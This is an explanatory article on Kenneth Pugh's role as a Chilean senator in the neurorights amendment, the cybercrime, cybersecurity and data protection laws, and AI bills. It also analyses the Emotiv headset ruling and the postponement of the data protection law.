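# Kenneth Pugh and Chile's laws on neurorights, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence

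## Kenneth Pugh's career and his part in each law

Kenneth Pugh (born 1959) is a retired vice admiral of the Chilean Navy who represented the region of Valparaíso in the Senate from 11 March 2018 to 11 March 2026. In those eight years Chile added a protection for brain activity to its Constitution, replaced its law on computer crime, created a national cybersecurity agency, rewrote its rules on personal data and began debating how to regulate artificial intelligence. Pugh worked on most of this, but his part varied greatly between laws. He was the first signatory of a 2023 bill on crimes committed with AI. He contributed only a speech and a vote to the constitutional amendment that made Chile known for "neurorights" (proposed rights that protect a person's brain activity, brain data and mental freedom from misuse of technology).

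### From the Navy to the Senate

Pugh entered politics late, after 35 years in the Navy. He graduated from the Arturo Prat Naval Academy as an ensign in January 1979. *Senador Kenneth Pugh (República de Chile)*, a short biography on Florida International University's website, describes him as a naval weapons engineer specialising in electronics. He also has a master's degree in naval and maritime sciences, specialising in strategy, but no training in law or neuroscience.

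Pugh commanded a missile boat, a frigate and a destroyer, but the postings most relevant to his later legislation were ashore. He became Director of Naval Intelligence in 2010, left in December 2011 to command the First Naval Zone in Valparaíso, and later returned to the intelligence post for a shorter period. President Sebastián Piñera promoted him to vice admiral in 2012. Pugh's last post before he retired from the Navy in 2014 was head of personnel.

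In 2017 Pugh ran for the Senate as an independent backed by National Renewal, a centre-right party. He received only a little over 14,000 votes himself, a small number for a senator, but won a seat because his running mate Francisco Chahuán polled so well that their list took two. Chile uses the D'Hondt method, which divides each region's seats among lists of candidates according to each list's total vote. Chahuán later co-authored the neurorights amendment. Pugh chose not to run again in 2025.

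Since leaving office, Pugh has written for the newspaper La Tercera. His author page there, *Kenneth Pugh*, describes him as a former senator and expert in cybersecurity and digital power. His main statement on AI since then is a column of 23 September 2026, *La IA que Chile sí puede gobernar* ("The AI that Chile can govern") (Pugh, 2026). In it he asked how a country should govern AI when it builds no frontier models but will inevitably use them. He wrote as someone who had worked on protecting critical infrastructure, and he connected the question to the cybersecurity law, which already places security and reporting duties on providers of essential services.

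### How a bill becomes law

A Chilean bill starts either as a motion (*moción*) from members of Congress or as a message (*mensaje*) from the President. Under the Constitution, no more than five senators can sign a motion, and only the President can introduce bills on some subjects, including public spending and the creation of new public services. A senator who wanted a national cybersecurity agency could therefore argue for one, draft a plan and lobby the government, but could not introduce the bill to create it. Each bill gets a bulletin number (*boletín*), which it keeps throughout its passage, and a separate law number if it passes.

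The neurorights amendment is a good example of the stages that follow, because the Library of Congress has arranged its papers in order. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) opens with the motion of 7 October 2020. The Senate committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation (the Future Challenges committee) then studied the text and wrote a first report. The full Senate debated it next, at the stage when senators hold the general vote on whether to legislate at all. A bill that passes this vote is open to amendments, called *indicaciones*, and the list of those for the neurorights text fits on a single page. The committee considered the amendments in a second report. The full Senate then debated the text again, at the stage when senators hold the detailed vote on individual provisions. Finally, the Senate sent the text to the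 Chamber of Deputies.

The second chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the chamber where it began, and if the two still disagree, a joint committee of senators and deputies looks for a compromise. The President then signs the bill or sends it back with observations. A constitutional amendment goes through much the same process but needs more votes. In 2021, a change to the chapter on rights required the votes of two-thirds of all sitting members in each chamber.

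A senator can act at any of these points, and press reports tend not to distinguish between them. The legislators who introduce a motion choose the problem and write the first text. Committee members hear the experts and decide which amendments to recommend, so a few people have considerable control over the wording. Senators outside the committee can also propose amendments, as can the President, who may even propose a substitute for the whole bill. A floor speech puts a senator's reasons on the public record, where judges and scholars can later consult them, but it doesn't change the law's wording. A vote helps pass or defeat a text that others have usually already settled.

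### What Pugh did on each one

The table lists the measures relevant to judging Pugh's record. "Promoted" means that he argued for a law and helped advance it as a senator but was not its author.

| Measure | Origin | Date and status | Pugh's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurorights amendment | Motion by five senators, 7 October 2020 | Law 21.383, October 2021 | Spoke and voted for it; not an author |
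| Neuroprotection bill, meant to give the amendment detailed rules | Motion by the same five senators, October 2020 | Bulletin 13.828-19; still a bill when the amendment became law | Not an author |
| Cybercrime law | Presidential message, 2018 | Law 21.459, 2022 | Promoted it; not its author |
| Cybersecurity law | Presidential message, 2022 | Law 21.663, April 2024 | Promoted it; not its author |
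| Data protection law | Presidential message and a senators' motion, both 2017, later merged | Law 21.719, 2024 | Promoted it; not yet a senator when it began |
| Bill on crimes committed with AI | Motion, 2023 | Bill | First signatory |
| Government AI bill | Presidential message, May 2024 | Bulletin 16.821-19; government preparing a substitute text in September 2026 | Not an author; commented on the debate after leaving office |

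Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti proposed the neurorights amendment, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile. The Constitution allows no more than five names on a motion, so the absence of Pugh's doesn't show that he was lukewarm. It does mean that the idea and the first draft came from others, with Girardi named first on the motion.

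Pugh specialised in the subjects of the three digital laws, which cover cybercrime, cybersecurity and data protection, in a way that he never did with neurorights. Presidents sent the cybercrime and cybersecurity bills to Congress, and the data protection bill was already there before he won his seat, but he spoke for these subjects both in Chile and abroad. In November 2022 he presented Chile's experience with computer crime legislation at a regional forum in Costa Rica, and two years later he explained the cybersecurity law to the Mexican Senate. He can fairly be called one of the main promoters of these laws. How much of their wording is his can be determined only from the amendments and committee reports on each bill.

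The bill in the last row of the table, which President Gabriel Boric sent in 2024, is still pending. Pugh mentioned in his September column that the government was preparing an *indicación sustitutiva*, an amendment that replaces the text of a bill. Science minister Ximena Lincolao indicated its direction in an interview published in La Tercera on 4 October, which reported that the government wanted a flexible framework law that would leave room for technological development (Gómez, 2026). If the bill becomes law, its text may therefore be rather different from Boric's version.

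### Did he chair the Future Challenges committee?

Accounts of Chile's neurorights work often describe Pugh as chair of the Future Challenges committee, which wrote both Senate reports on the amendment. Whoever chaired the committee in 2020 or 2021 would have run the hearings and strongly influenced the text.

Pugh joined the Comisión Desafíos del Futuro in March 2022, five months after the neurorights amendment became law, so he could not have worked on it as a member of the committee. He does not seem to have stayed long. A 2022 strategy paper with a foreword by Pugh describes him as a member, but he is not on the membership lists for 2023 and 2024 in the committee's report on long-term planning, *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024).

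Pugh could have served as chair at some other time after March 2022, but there is no record of it, so the evidence supports only the title "member". Even a later term as chair would not give him a role in drafting an amendment that Congress had already passed.

He did chair two other committees, which may have caused the confusion. He headed the committee on Ethics and Transparency from April 2022. He also joined the National Defence committee in his first month as a senator and later chaired it. In the Senate's account of the 2023–2024 legislative year, its president thanked four committees and their chairs, including Pugh at Defence, for their work on a security agenda that produced 23 bills against crime, drug trafficking and organised crime (Senado de Chile, 2024). Defence suits his background better than Future Challenges does, and he served on it longer.

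### Chile Digital 2035

Pugh's short time on the Future Challenges committee (Comisión Desafíos del Futuro) produced one substantial document, *Chile Digital 2035*, a long-term strategy for the country's digital transformation. It was launched on 19 May 2022 with the support of universities, civil society groups and ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Pugh and Órdenes, a fellow member of the committee, presented its cybersecurity part. They wrote in the foreword that the strategy would commit three consecutive governments over twelve years.

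Pugh's contribution is easier to identify here than in most of the laws. The paper credits his legislative team with its diagram of the legal framework for cybersecurity and with its planning model, which works on timescales of twelve years, four years (a presidential term) and one year. A yearly check of the tasks written into the Budget Law was meant to keep later governments to the plan. This is sensible but weak, because a strategy has no legal force and a government that loses interest can leave the tasks out of its next budget.

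Chile started from a weak position in cybersecurity. It ranked 74th in the world in the 2020 index of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, behind Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. It also averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 on a University of Oxford model that grades the maturity of a country's cybersecurity.

The strategy answers with five objectives:

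1. a national cybersecurity system that can withstand attacks and recover from them;
2. a culture of cybersecurity among the public;
3. skilled people and a domestic industry;
4. effective laws and the prosecution of cybercrime;
5. international cooperation and regional leadership.

These headings cover dozens of proposals, some broad and some very specific. Children would learn "cyber-hygiene" from the age of two, and talent-spotting programmes would start at fourteen. People would get a new digital identity with biometrics and two-factor authentication. A national cybersecurity institute would open in Valparaíso, the region that Pugh represented. Researchers who find and report security flaws would have legal protection, and the state would find a way to register the owners of SIM cards.

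According to the International Telecommunication Union, Chile was already strong in its laws and its arrangements for cooperation, but weak in technical matters and in its capacity to put plans into practice. New laws alone would not fix those weaknesses, and much of the strategy is about training, networks and institutions.

Two of the strategy's largest proposals, a national cybersecurity agency and a data protection agency, became law in 2024. Comisión Desafíos del Futuro noted at the time of the strategy that the data protection bill was already before the Senate and that a bill on cybersecurity governance had recently entered Congress. The strategy combined reforms already under way with others that Pugh wanted, so it is better evidence of his priorities than of his influence on either law.

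## Neurorights: protecting brain activity and brain data

Senators debating the neurorights amendment often confused mental integrity, mental privacy and brain data. Mental integrity concerns changes to the mind, so a device that alters someone's mood or memory without permission violates it even if the device records nothing. Mental privacy concerns access. A company violates it by collecting a person's brain signals and passing them to strangers, even if the person's mind is unchanged. Brain data is the information that mental privacy protects. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) call it "neurodata" and apply the word to the electrical activity that a consumer headset picks up. The first draft of the amendment came close to protecting mental integrity without protecting mental privacy.

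The proposal came from Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University who led the Morningside Group of neuroscientists with his colleague Sara Goering. Yuste raised it at the Congreso del Futuro, a yearly science event organised by the Senate. His group wanted five new human rights:

1. mental privacy, which covers a person's brain data;
2. personal identity and autonomy;
3. free will and self-determination;
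4. fair access to cognitive enhancement, so that it does not create new inequalities;
5. protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions.

Senator Guido Girardi and four co-authors turned this into a motion. *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), by the Comisión Desafíos del Futuro, Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación, lists all five as members of the committee, with Girardi as chair. Girardi told the Senate that the Morningside scientists, together with Chilean universities, had written almost all of the proposal.

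### The first text and the final one

The senators' first text prohibited any authority or individual from using technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's physical and psychological integrity without due consent. Only a statute could limit this right or set the requirements for consent. The motion's explanatory pages discuss brain data at length, but the article covered only altering people, so it would have been hard to apply to a headset that only records brain activity.

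The legislative history from the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile shows how the wording changed. The science minister, Andrés Couve, argued that the Constitution should contain only the essentials and that a new clause should not disturb the other rights in article 19. President Piñera proposed a single sentence that required science and technology to serve people and respect their life and integrity, but did not mention consent or the brain. Girardi wanted to go further than the original text by adding a right to "cerebral inviolability" and separate protection for neural data under the privacy guarantee. Coloma proposed wording on medical interventions. Government staff and the senators' advisers merged the three proposals, and the committee approved the result by three votes to none.

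The final amendment begins with Piñera's principle. It then leaves legislators to set by statute the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using technology on people, and obliges them to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Congress strengthened the version that senators approved in April 2021, which lacked the word "restrictions" and required the statute only to "tend towards" such protection.

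The final text therefore added brain data to the Constitution but dropped the ban and the reference to consent. Yuste told the committee that the changes made the text more precise. That may be true from a scientist's point of view, but it is hard to agree legally, because a rule against doing certain things to other people was replaced by a text that mostly directs Congress to write a law.

### Pugh's argument on the Senate floor

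Pugh spoke on 16 December 2020, in the debate on whether to legislate at all. His speech rests on four premises.

He began by arguing that law usually lags behind technology, so legislators should pass broad rules before new technology arrives. Girardi made the same case using the example of online platforms, which Congress had left unregulated until they were too powerful to control.

Critics in Chilean law journals answered that the sponsors had used technical milestones of doubtful importance to create a false sense of urgency. The Senate record partly supports them. The motion describes a demonstration by Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, in which a wireless device recorded a pig's neural activity as it ran around its pen. On the Senate floor, Girardi described this as a brain-to-brain interface that transmits thoughts, and he said that neurotechnology could already read the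 unconscious. Pugh was more careful in December, when he called the brain a computer that we have not yet deciphered, but by April 2021 he too was telling senators that hackers could read and implant information in a brain.

These exaggerations don't invalidate the premise, because a rule can be made before the technology exists. López Silva and Madrid (2022) trace the amendment to concern about how neurotechnology could affect society. Neuralink missed its target of a working product in 2020 but began implanting devices in people in 2024. The better objection came from Senator José Miguel Insulza, who doubted that Chile knew enough to turn the amendment into a sensible statute and keep it up to date. He abstained at first in December, then changed his vote.

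Pugh's second premise was that people own their personal data. He called it the first private property that people are born with, and said that others therefore need the owner's consent to use it. He linked this to the 2018 constitutional reform, which had already added the protection of personal data to article 19.

That link invites the objection that existing rights were enough. The Constitution already protected psychological integrity before 2021, as Senator Francisco Huenchumilla pointed out, and courts elsewhere adapt old clauses to new circumstances. Senator Rabindranath Quinteros cited a University of Valparaíso document that described neurorights as protecting old human rights from new threats. According to the motion, brain data is more than ordinary personal data because it could expose thoughts, desires and emotions that people have never expressed. Amunátegui Perelló, who attended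 the Senate committee's hearings as a law professor, also argues in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* (2025) that the technology makes neurorights necessary.

In his December speech, Pugh did little to answer the objection, because he treated brain data as one more kind of personal data. He answered it better in April, when he said that the earlier reform protected people's data and this one would protect "the essence of the person", by which he meant the freedom to decide.

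According to the official transcript, he said that a person's authorisation could be "expressed in tacit form". Tacit consent is consent that others infer from behaviour, such as continuing to use a device. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his sentence, which was about preventing others from controlling people. He may have misspoken, but he did not correct the remark in April, when he left consent out.

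The third premise came from his own field. If people are going to connect their brains to computers, the connection has to be secure, so there can be no digital transformation without cybersecurity. Senator Jaime Quintana, who spoke next, credited him with adding a new dimension to the debate. The point is sound but covers only part of the problem, because good security keeps intruders out but doesn't protect users from a company they have given access.

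Finally, Pugh warned of a Big Brother or police state that reads minds or, worse, installs a way of thinking so that everyone thinks alike. He cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

The criticism that the amendment is vague matters most to someone with this fear, who would want a clear limit on what the state may do. The first text named "authority" as well as individuals, but the final one names neither. Andrés Varela, a lawyer and university administrator, had warned the committee about police work, court investigations and employment, where people may not be free to refuse. The philosopher Abel Wajnerman asked whether mental privacy was absolute or whether a court order could override it. The amendment settles neither issue. Its key phrase, information that comes from brain activity, is also very broad, because read literally it covers everything a person says or types.

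Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology, defended the general wording because it would cover future technologies as well as today's neurotechnology. That is a fair defence of a constitutional clause if a statute supplies the definitions.

Pugh ended by congratulating the authors, and voted with the 37 senators in favour. Nobody voted against. He spoke again on 21 April 2021, when the Senate approved the revised text with 39 votes, including his. This time he talked more about AI. He said that free expression is a right of humans and not of bots, and that there are no ethical algorithms, only ethical programmers. He also said that he and others had been able to contribute amendments to "the bill that will be discussed". The constitutional text received only three amendments, from Piñera, Girardi and Coloma, so Pugh must have meant the companion bill.

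### The neuroprotection bill

The companion bill, meant to supply the detail, defines neurorights as new human rights that protect the privacy and integrity of the conscious and unconscious mind from abusive uses of neurotechnology.

The bill follows what Yuste called the medical model. He explained to the committee that Chile's Health Code already covers drugs and anything that requires brain surgery. It does not cover head-worn devices sold as consumer electronics, and the bill would bring them under it. Medical panels would decide who may receive cognitive enhancement, much as they decide on transplants, so that access would not depend on wealth.

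As Girardi described it, the bill gives neural data the legal status of an organ. Nobody could trade in it, and using neurotechnology on a person would require a medical reason. This is hard to reconcile with Pugh's second premise, because an owner can normally sell what he owns, while treating brain data like an organ would prevent anyone from selling it, including the person it came from.

Quinteros thought that even the organ comparison was too weak. He argued that people could give up their brain's functions remotely while the organ stayed in place, and that not even consent could justify outside control of a mind for purposes that are not strictly medical. The model can also be too strict. María Teresa Muñoz, a university vice-rector, told the committee that neurofeedback, a non-invasive technique, was already freely available on the market. A strict medical requirement would presumably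 restrict much of its use, including harmless uses.

The bill leaves little room for Pugh's notion of tacit consent. Senator Alejandro Guillier told the Senate that the use of neural data should require free and informed consent, as a transplant does. Article 5 would require those who apply a neurotechnology to state its possible physical, cognitive and emotional effects. The philosopher Lorena Echeverría conceded that nobody could list every cognitive and emotional effect, but thought people had to know that such risks exist. Continuing to use a device does not show that a person knows this. The bill appears to restrict even explicit consent, since *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) discusses the bill's prohibitions together with the limits of consent.

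Researchers had a different worry, that new protections could obstruct their work. Eduardo Hebel, rector of the Universidad de La Frontera, said that Chile's law on patients' rights had slowed research in areas such as neuropharmacology and driven clinical trials abroad. Paulina Ramos, a lawyer and bioethicist, warned that the interpretation of one article in existing health law had excluded people with disabilities almost entirely. Girardi replied that the sponsors wanted a balance and did not intend to obstruct research. That does little to answer Hebel and Ramos, who were describing unintended harm from earlier laws. Using existing statutes would not remove the risk either. *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383*, a thesis in the University of Chile's repository, draws on the laws on patients' rights and human research to develop the new constitutional right, but the patients' rights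 law is the one Hebel criticized.

Congress approved the amendment within about a year, but the bill was still pending when the Supreme Court decided its first neurorights case in August 2023. The bill does not appear to have become law by late 2026, and there is no sign that Pugh worked on it after he joined the Future Challenges committee in 2022. The delay is a problem for his first premise, because Chile legislated early only at the level of principle, and the usual lag returned when Congress had to write the rules.

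### The Emotiv headset

The case concerned the Insight, a wireless headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which sensors on the head record the brain's electrical activity. The device derives information about gestures, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity from these signals. Girardi, the amendment's lead author, was the buyer who sued, and Emotiv accused him of using the courts for his own ends.

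According to the ruling by the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), Girardi ordered an Insight from Emotiv's website and received it in March 2022. He accepted the company's terms when he created an account and again when he installed the software. Because he used the free licence rather than the paid "PRO" version, he could not export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. Girardi complained that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification and the sale of his brain data, and that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed the account.

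He brought an action for protection, a remedy for people who believe that someone is violating their constitutional rights. He asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did so, and delete his data.

Emotiv argued that Girardi had expressly consented and could withdraw his consent at any time, but had never asked to. It said the risks he listed were hypothetical and applied to any online service. It also said the data it kept for research was anonymous and encrypted, and was therefore statistical data not covered by the privacy law then in force. The health authorities supported Emotiv's case by reporting that the Insight needed no authorisation before sale, but customs could find no import certificate for it. The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's claim in May 2023.

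The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. Its most concrete ground was that Emotiv needed consent before using anyone's brain data for research. Chile's law on scientific research involving humans requires this consent to be prior, express, free and informed, and making the data anonymous afterwards did not remove the requirement. Emotiv also could not treat a customer's acceptance of a device's terms as tacit consent to research. It had to ask specifically and state the purpose of the study. Emotiv would have had a much better case under Pugh's wording of December 2020.

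The court also held that the relevant authority must examine a technology of this kind before companies may sell it, because it gives access to something that was once entirely private. It found violations of the guarantees of integrity and privacy. Girardi had also invoked the constitutional right to property, but the court did not include it in its findings, so the ruling did not rest on Pugh's idea of brain data as property.

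Girardi got less than he asked for. The court told Emotiv to delete his data, and ordered the health and customs authorities to evaluate the device and make sure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. It did not ban sales in the meantime or rewrite the privacy policy.

Even without the amendment, the court could probably have ordered the deletion and sent the certificate problem back to customs. The judges quoted the amendment first and called it a "direct mandate of protection", which is a bold reading of a clause addressed mainly to legislators. But the rule on consent came from the research law, the missing certificate was a customs matter, and the Constitution already included a right to privacy. To that extent, the critics who thought existing rights were sufficient were correct.

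The court required an examination before sale, even though the health authorities had said that no rule did. Here the amendment probably did make a difference, though a contestable one, because the judges were filling a gap that the Constitution leaves to statute. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) discusses the ruling as a question of how far courts should defer to expert agencies. *Protección de datos neuronales* (Garcés Ramírez) finds both innovations and omissions in the ruling, and notes that these have led to criticism and doubts. The court did not say what standard a headset has to meet, so without the neuroprotection bill, the health authorities have to work that out from laws written for medical products, which they say do not cover the Insight.

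## Digital trust: the laws on cybercrime, cybersecurity and personal data

The headset case concerned one device, but Pugh was more broadly interested in whether people can rely on digital services. He calls this *confianza digital*, or digital trust. His slides, *Avances y desfíos digitales 2024* (Pugh, 2024), link it to a "digital contract" that provides legal certainty for the digital acts of the state, of people and companies, and of devices connected to the network. In practice, someone who signs a contract or applies for a benefit online should be able to depend on it afterwards.

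The slides also contain a map of Chile's digital laws, three of which Pugh pairs with an international or European model. He pairs the cybercrime law with the Budapest Convention, an international treaty; the cybersecurity law with NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services; and the data protection law with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Digital trust therefore includes the state's duties to punish attacks, secure essential systems and protect personal data.

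The laws on cybercrime, cybersecurity and personal data are best treated together because each addresses problems the others don't. Prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. A security regulator can demand backups but has little role when a company misuses records it holds lawfully. Pugh's definition of digital trust oddly includes devices, which can't be held responsible for breaking a promise. Legal certainty about devices therefore has to mean rules for whoever makes or runs them.

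### The cybercrime law

Until 2022, Chile prosecuted computer crime under a four-article law from 1993. It covered destroying systems and data, and entering a system to take or learn information, but had no offence of computer fraud or forgery. Law 21.459 replaced it with eight offences: seriously obstructing a computer system, entering one without authorisation, intercepting data, damaging data, forging data, dealing in data that someone else obtained illegally, committing computer fraud, and supplying tools or passwords for some of these crimes.

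Most of this list follows the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that Chile joined in 2017. Its members agree to punish a common set of offences, give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with each other's cases. The common definitions matter because many countries help only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. Chile's law also lets prosecutors require a company to preserve data while they seek permission to see it, since logs can disappear within days. These measures don't reach attackers in a country outside the treaty, such as Russia, if that country is unwilling to help.

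A broad offence of unauthorised access creates a problem for security researchers, who look for flaws using many of the same methods as criminal hackers. The 2022 law protected researchers only if they had the express permission of the system's owner, and an owner who did not want to hear about flaws could refuse it.

Congress loosened this two years later, through article 55 of the cybersecurity law. *Ley N°21.663 Marco de Ciberseguridad*, Villanueva's presentation for the National Cybersecurity Agency (ANCI), sets out the conditions for avoiding criminal punishment. Researchers must register with ANCI, tell it before they enter a system, and immediately report what they find to ANCI and the person responsible for the system. They may do only what is necessary to confirm the flaw, and may not use malicious code, deceive staff, copy data out or publish the flaw.

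The exemption from seeking the owner's consent covers only state systems, so a researcher still needs consent to test a private bank or clinic. The ban on publication also puts researchers at a disadvantage, because the threat of disclosure often makes a slow organisation repair its software. Still, the change gives researchers in Chile a legal way to look for flaws in government systems without an invitation. Pugh had asked for legal protection for researchers in the 2022 strategy, so the result is close to what he wanted, though this does not show that he wrote the wording.

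### The cybersecurity law

President Piñera sent the cybersecurity bill to the Senate on 2 March 2022, nine days before he left office. Piñera (2022), in *Proyecto de ley marco sobre ciberseguridad e infraestructura crítica de la información*, argued that Chile urgently needed an institution to coordinate public and private defences. Under the bill, the Interior Ministry would decide by decree which sectors were essential. The new agency would regulate state bodies, and private institutions only if they had no sector regulator.

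The law published under President Boric two years later, on 8 April 2024, gave the agency a larger role. Under Diario Oficial's *Ley Marco de Ciberseguridad* (2024), ANCI issues binding standards for all the institutions the law covers and decides which of them face the strictest rules.

The law covers "essential services", which include all state administration and private activities such as electricity, water, fuel, telecommunications, banking, transport, hospitals and the production of medicines. ANCI can add services after a public consultation. It also designates some of the institutions that provide these services as "operators of vital importance". These institutions must depend on computer networks to provide their service, and an attack on them must be one that could significantly harm public order, essential services or the work of the state. ANCI can also designate a private company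 outside the essential services if it has become critical to the country's supplies or is particularly exposed to risk. ANCI must review the list of operators at least every three years.

Everyone covered must take permanent measures to prevent, report and resolve incidents. Operators of vital importance must also run a continuous system for managing security risks, hold drills, train their staff, appoint a cybersecurity delegate and get their service continuity plans certified.

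An institution that suffers an incident with potentially significant effects reports it to the National CSIRT, the state's incident response team, in stages:

1. an early alert within three hours of learning of it;
2. an update within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact, or within 24 hours if the institution is an operator of vital importance and the incident affects its essential service;
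3. a final report within 15 days of the early alert, covering the likely cause and the measures taken.

If the incident is still going on after 15 days, a progress report replaces the final one. Operators of vital importance must also adopt an action plan within seven days.

Three hours is very little time for an organisation to report an incident it may not yet understand. The law allows for this by requiring only notice of the event in the first report, with the analysis to follow later. This is reasonable, because an early alert can help other institutions block the same attack, but it assumes that somebody who knows the procedure is on duty.

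Villanueva's presentation describes supervision and punishment as a last resort, but the fines are large. Chile sets them in UTM, a monthly tax unit worth about US$73 in late 2026.

| Infringement | Example | Maximum fine | Maximum for operators of vital importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Late delivery of information not needed to manage an incident | 5,000 UTM (about $365,000) | 10,000 UTM (about $730,000) |
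| Serious | Failure to report an incident | 10,000 UTM (about $730,000) | 20,000 UTM (about $1.5 million) |
| Very serious | False information needed to manage an incident | 20,000 UTM (about $1.5 million) | 40,000 UTM (about $2.9 million) |

ANCI began work on 1 January 2025, and the reporting duties and fines took effect that March. In a serious incident, ANCI can demand access to an institution's networks if it cannot manage the incident otherwise. If a private institution objects, ANCI needs authorisation from a judge of the Santiago Court of Appeals, who must first hear both sides. The law also requires ANCI to work with the intelligence services to identify threats to national security. The judge's role is probably the law's most important safeguard against the surveillance state that Pugh said in 2020 he feared.

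The safeguard for personal data is weaker. When ANCI asks for information about an incident, it must have the data anonymised, but only where this does not hinder its work. For the purposes of the law, an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is not personal data. This fits poorly with the GDPR, which appears on Pugh's map, because the EU's highest court has treated IP addresses as personal data when whoever holds them has legal means of identifying the user.

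ANCI can set cybersecurity standards for digital devices sold to consumers, such as the Emotiv headset, and require warnings about their risks. It could therefore set part of the standard that the Supreme Court left open, but only the part about preventing unauthorized access.

The usual objections to a law like this are cost, capacity and overlap. On cost, the law requires ANCI to set different measures for different kinds of organisation and to consider what small companies can manage, but how much this helps them depends on the standards ANCI writes. On capacity, under the law ANCI gives technical help to victims only when its staff, equipment and money allow, so a small institution under attack may get a deadline from ANCI but little help.

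Many essential services already have a regulator, so overlap with ANCI is a problem. The law gives the sector regulator priority in supervising and punishing within its own field, under its own rules, and ANCI acts in the remaining cases. Where an institution must notify several authorities, ANCI must try to provide a single window for all of them, but the law's wording (*procurará*) does not require it to succeed.

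Mediabanco credits Pugh with an active role in the debate on the law and on data protection, in its report on a webinar where he explained the law to insurers' clients and others. He also helped build expert support for the law. UNICARIBE, a Dominican university he visited after leaving office, describes a Future Challenges committee book on cybersecurity that brought together nearly 140 specialists, and says many of its ideas anticipated later debates. Neither account attributes a specific article of the law to him.

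### The data protection law

Chile has had a data protection law since 1999, but for most of that time it had little force. Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026), a guide from Austria's trade promotion office, says the 1999 law provided for no supervisory authority and no administrative penalties. People whose data a company misused had to go to court themselves. Law 21.719 rewrites almost all of the 1999 law along the lines of the GDPR.

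Under the new law, an organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data. One ground is consent, which must be free, informed, specific to a purpose and given through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The law therefore doesn't allow the "tacit" authorisation that Pugh mentioned in his 2020 speech. Other grounds include performing a contract, complying with a legal duty and pursuing a legitimate interest that doesn't override the person's rights.

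Sensitive data has stricter rules and normally requires express consent, with exceptions for cases such as medical emergencies. The definition covers data that reveals, among other things, ethnic origin, political affiliation, beliefs, health, sexual life, biometric features or a person's "human biological profile". It does not name brain data. An EEG recording that a hospital makes to diagnose epilepsy is plainly health data. Data from a headset that estimates how well its wearer is concentrating is harder to classify, because attention is not obviously a matter of health and the device doesn't use the signal to identify anyone. A court could include such data by reading the definition together with the neurorights amendment, but Congress could have settled the matter by naming brain data in the definition.

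A new Personal Data Protection Agency will supervise all this. ANCI's *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet for the public, gives the maximum fine as 20,000 UTM, or about $1.5 million.

The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but Congress voted in November to postpone it to 15 October 2027 (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*). The postponement then needed only the President's signature and publication.

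The immediate cause was that the agency did not exist. It should have been operating by 1 June 2026 (Marusic, 2026, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*), but in May the Senate rejected the government's nominees for its governing council. Pugh had left the Senate two months earlier. Associations of large companies then asked for a delay on grounds of legal certainty, because they did not want to comply with a law before there was an authority to interpret it.

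Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals and used to head Chile's transparency council, thought the state was mainly to blame. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he said the answer was to send the Senate new nominees quickly, and that any delay should last six months at most. A longer delay, he argued, would reward companies that had not prepared over those that had spent two years and a good deal of money preparing.

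Both sides could claim to be defending digital trust in Pugh's sense. Companies need to know how the agency will interpret the law, but the people whose data they hold also need certainty, which a law that is not in force does not give them. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that Felipe Harboe, a former senator, proposed keeping the substantive rules in force and applying the law in stages. This could have served both groups and would have been better than a general delay, since most of the missing guidance concerned how to comply, not whether people should have the rights.

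The Senate shortened the government's proposed delay by almost seven weeks and enlarged the agency's council from three members to five. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026) records the vote as 33 to 6. Councillors will serve a single six-year term, but the first five will have staggered terms of two, four or six years. Appointments still need the approval of two-thirds of all sitting senators, so the Senate could again leave the agency without a council. The postponement does provide for appointing the councillors early, which matters more than the date. El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to set up the agency and the agency publishes its guidance in time.

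Small companies have a stronger complaint about the burden of compliance than large ones. Kenneth Daniels, the head of a cybersecurity company, told 24 Horas, in *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026), that compliance is one more layer for a large firm but a disproportionate effort for a small one. His business benefits when firms take the problem seriously, but his point is hard to dispute. The law already allowed the agency to give small firms a written warning in its first twelve months. The government's postponement bill proposed extending this to firms of every size, according to *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año*, a note by the Santiago law firm Carey. That would have removed one of the advantages the law gives small firms.

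### Property or fundamental right?

Chilean law groups the protection of personal data with privacy, whereas Pugh sees personal data as private property. The 2018 constitutional reform, Law 21.096, placed data protection in article 19, number 4, next to private life and honour. Property is in number 24 of the same article.

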